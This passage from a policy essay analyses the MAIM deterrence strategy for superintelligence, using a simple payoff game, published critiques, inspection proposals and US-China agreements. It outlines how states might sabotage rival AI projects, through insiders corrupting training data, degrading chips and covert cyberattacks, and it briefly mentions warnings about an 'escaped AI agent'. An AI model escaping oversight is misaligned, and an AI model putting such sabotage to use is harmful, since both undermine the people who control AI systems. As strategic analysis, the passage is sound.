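Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other through threats, without first negotiating a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's work on AI.

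"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one state tries to build a superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether that state keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and no state would try because it would expect this. The paper claims that this deterrence already exists because AI projects are so easy to attack.

A rival would escalate in steps, first using spies to find out what a project is doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

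In the game, sabotage acts as the fine. If it destroyed the whole prize, F would be 8, and at h = 1 sabotage would need only a better than 25 per cent chance of success to deter racing. But the game leaves out what happens after the attack.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that deterrence of this kind risks military escalation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce the danger by making the steps of escalation clear to each other, building data centres far from cities, and relying on cyberattacks that leave few signs. The last suggestion weakens deterrence, however, because a company that blames a failed training run on a software bug will start again, and its government will not learn that anyone carried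 out a threat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that if companies learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, a dangerously unstable situation. The strategy paper replies that complete protection is unrealistic. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and employees could still betray the project. The paper also recommends that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences until the United States left it in 2002. MAIM would therefore need some of the formal agreement it is meant to do without.

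It is also unclear what would justify an attack, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections, so that rivals do not attack harmless sites by mistake. They suggest that AI systems could inspect each site and report only whether it complies. Inspections could work between governments that fear sabotage more than they fear inspectors, but hostile governments may conclude that an inspection would help the other side choose its targets.

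"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking AI dominance, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Events since 2025 give little support to that claim. The paper treats AI systems that improve AI as the most dangerous path to superintelligence, and Amodei says companies have already started down that path. No government has publicly threatened to sabotage the work. Governments may be making such threats in secret, or may think the danger is still distant, but a threat that isn't public is unlikely to deter many companies.

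In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself better able to withstand whatever AI brings, including a rival's new weapons, as an alternative to both racing and restriction. In the game, this raises the payoff of a state that restrains itself while its rival does not. If that payoff rose from 0 to 1, restraint would dominate whenever h was above 3, and the range in which restraint depends on trust would disappear. Better defences could therefore make an agreement easier, provided a rival did not mistake them for preparations to attack.

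### Agreements between rivals

Rivals have agreed on ways to reduce risk even while competing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during an arms race. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", when each country had tens of thousands of warheads. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

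Bessent treats limiting military AI with China and winning the race as separate subjects. When asked how the United States could do both, he said the question had "two very different" parts. The timing of the new chip rule fits his description, since it took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

Agreements are easiest to separate from national security competition when neither side has to give up any capability. A warning about an escaped AI agent does not slow the country that sends it. Requiring a person to approve each strike slows an army, which is probably why the Shenzhen understanding covers only "major" actions. A cap on training would directly limit the race, and neither government has proposed one.

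Measures that make racing safer can also make it more attractive. Suppose an incident channel reduced h from 3.5 to 2.5. If both states were racing anyway, the channel would raise each one's payoff from −3 to −1. But two states that trusted each other would have restrained themselves at 3.5, receiving 5 each, and would race at 2.5. This risk is a weak argument against the channel agreed in September, because neither government was offering to hold back.
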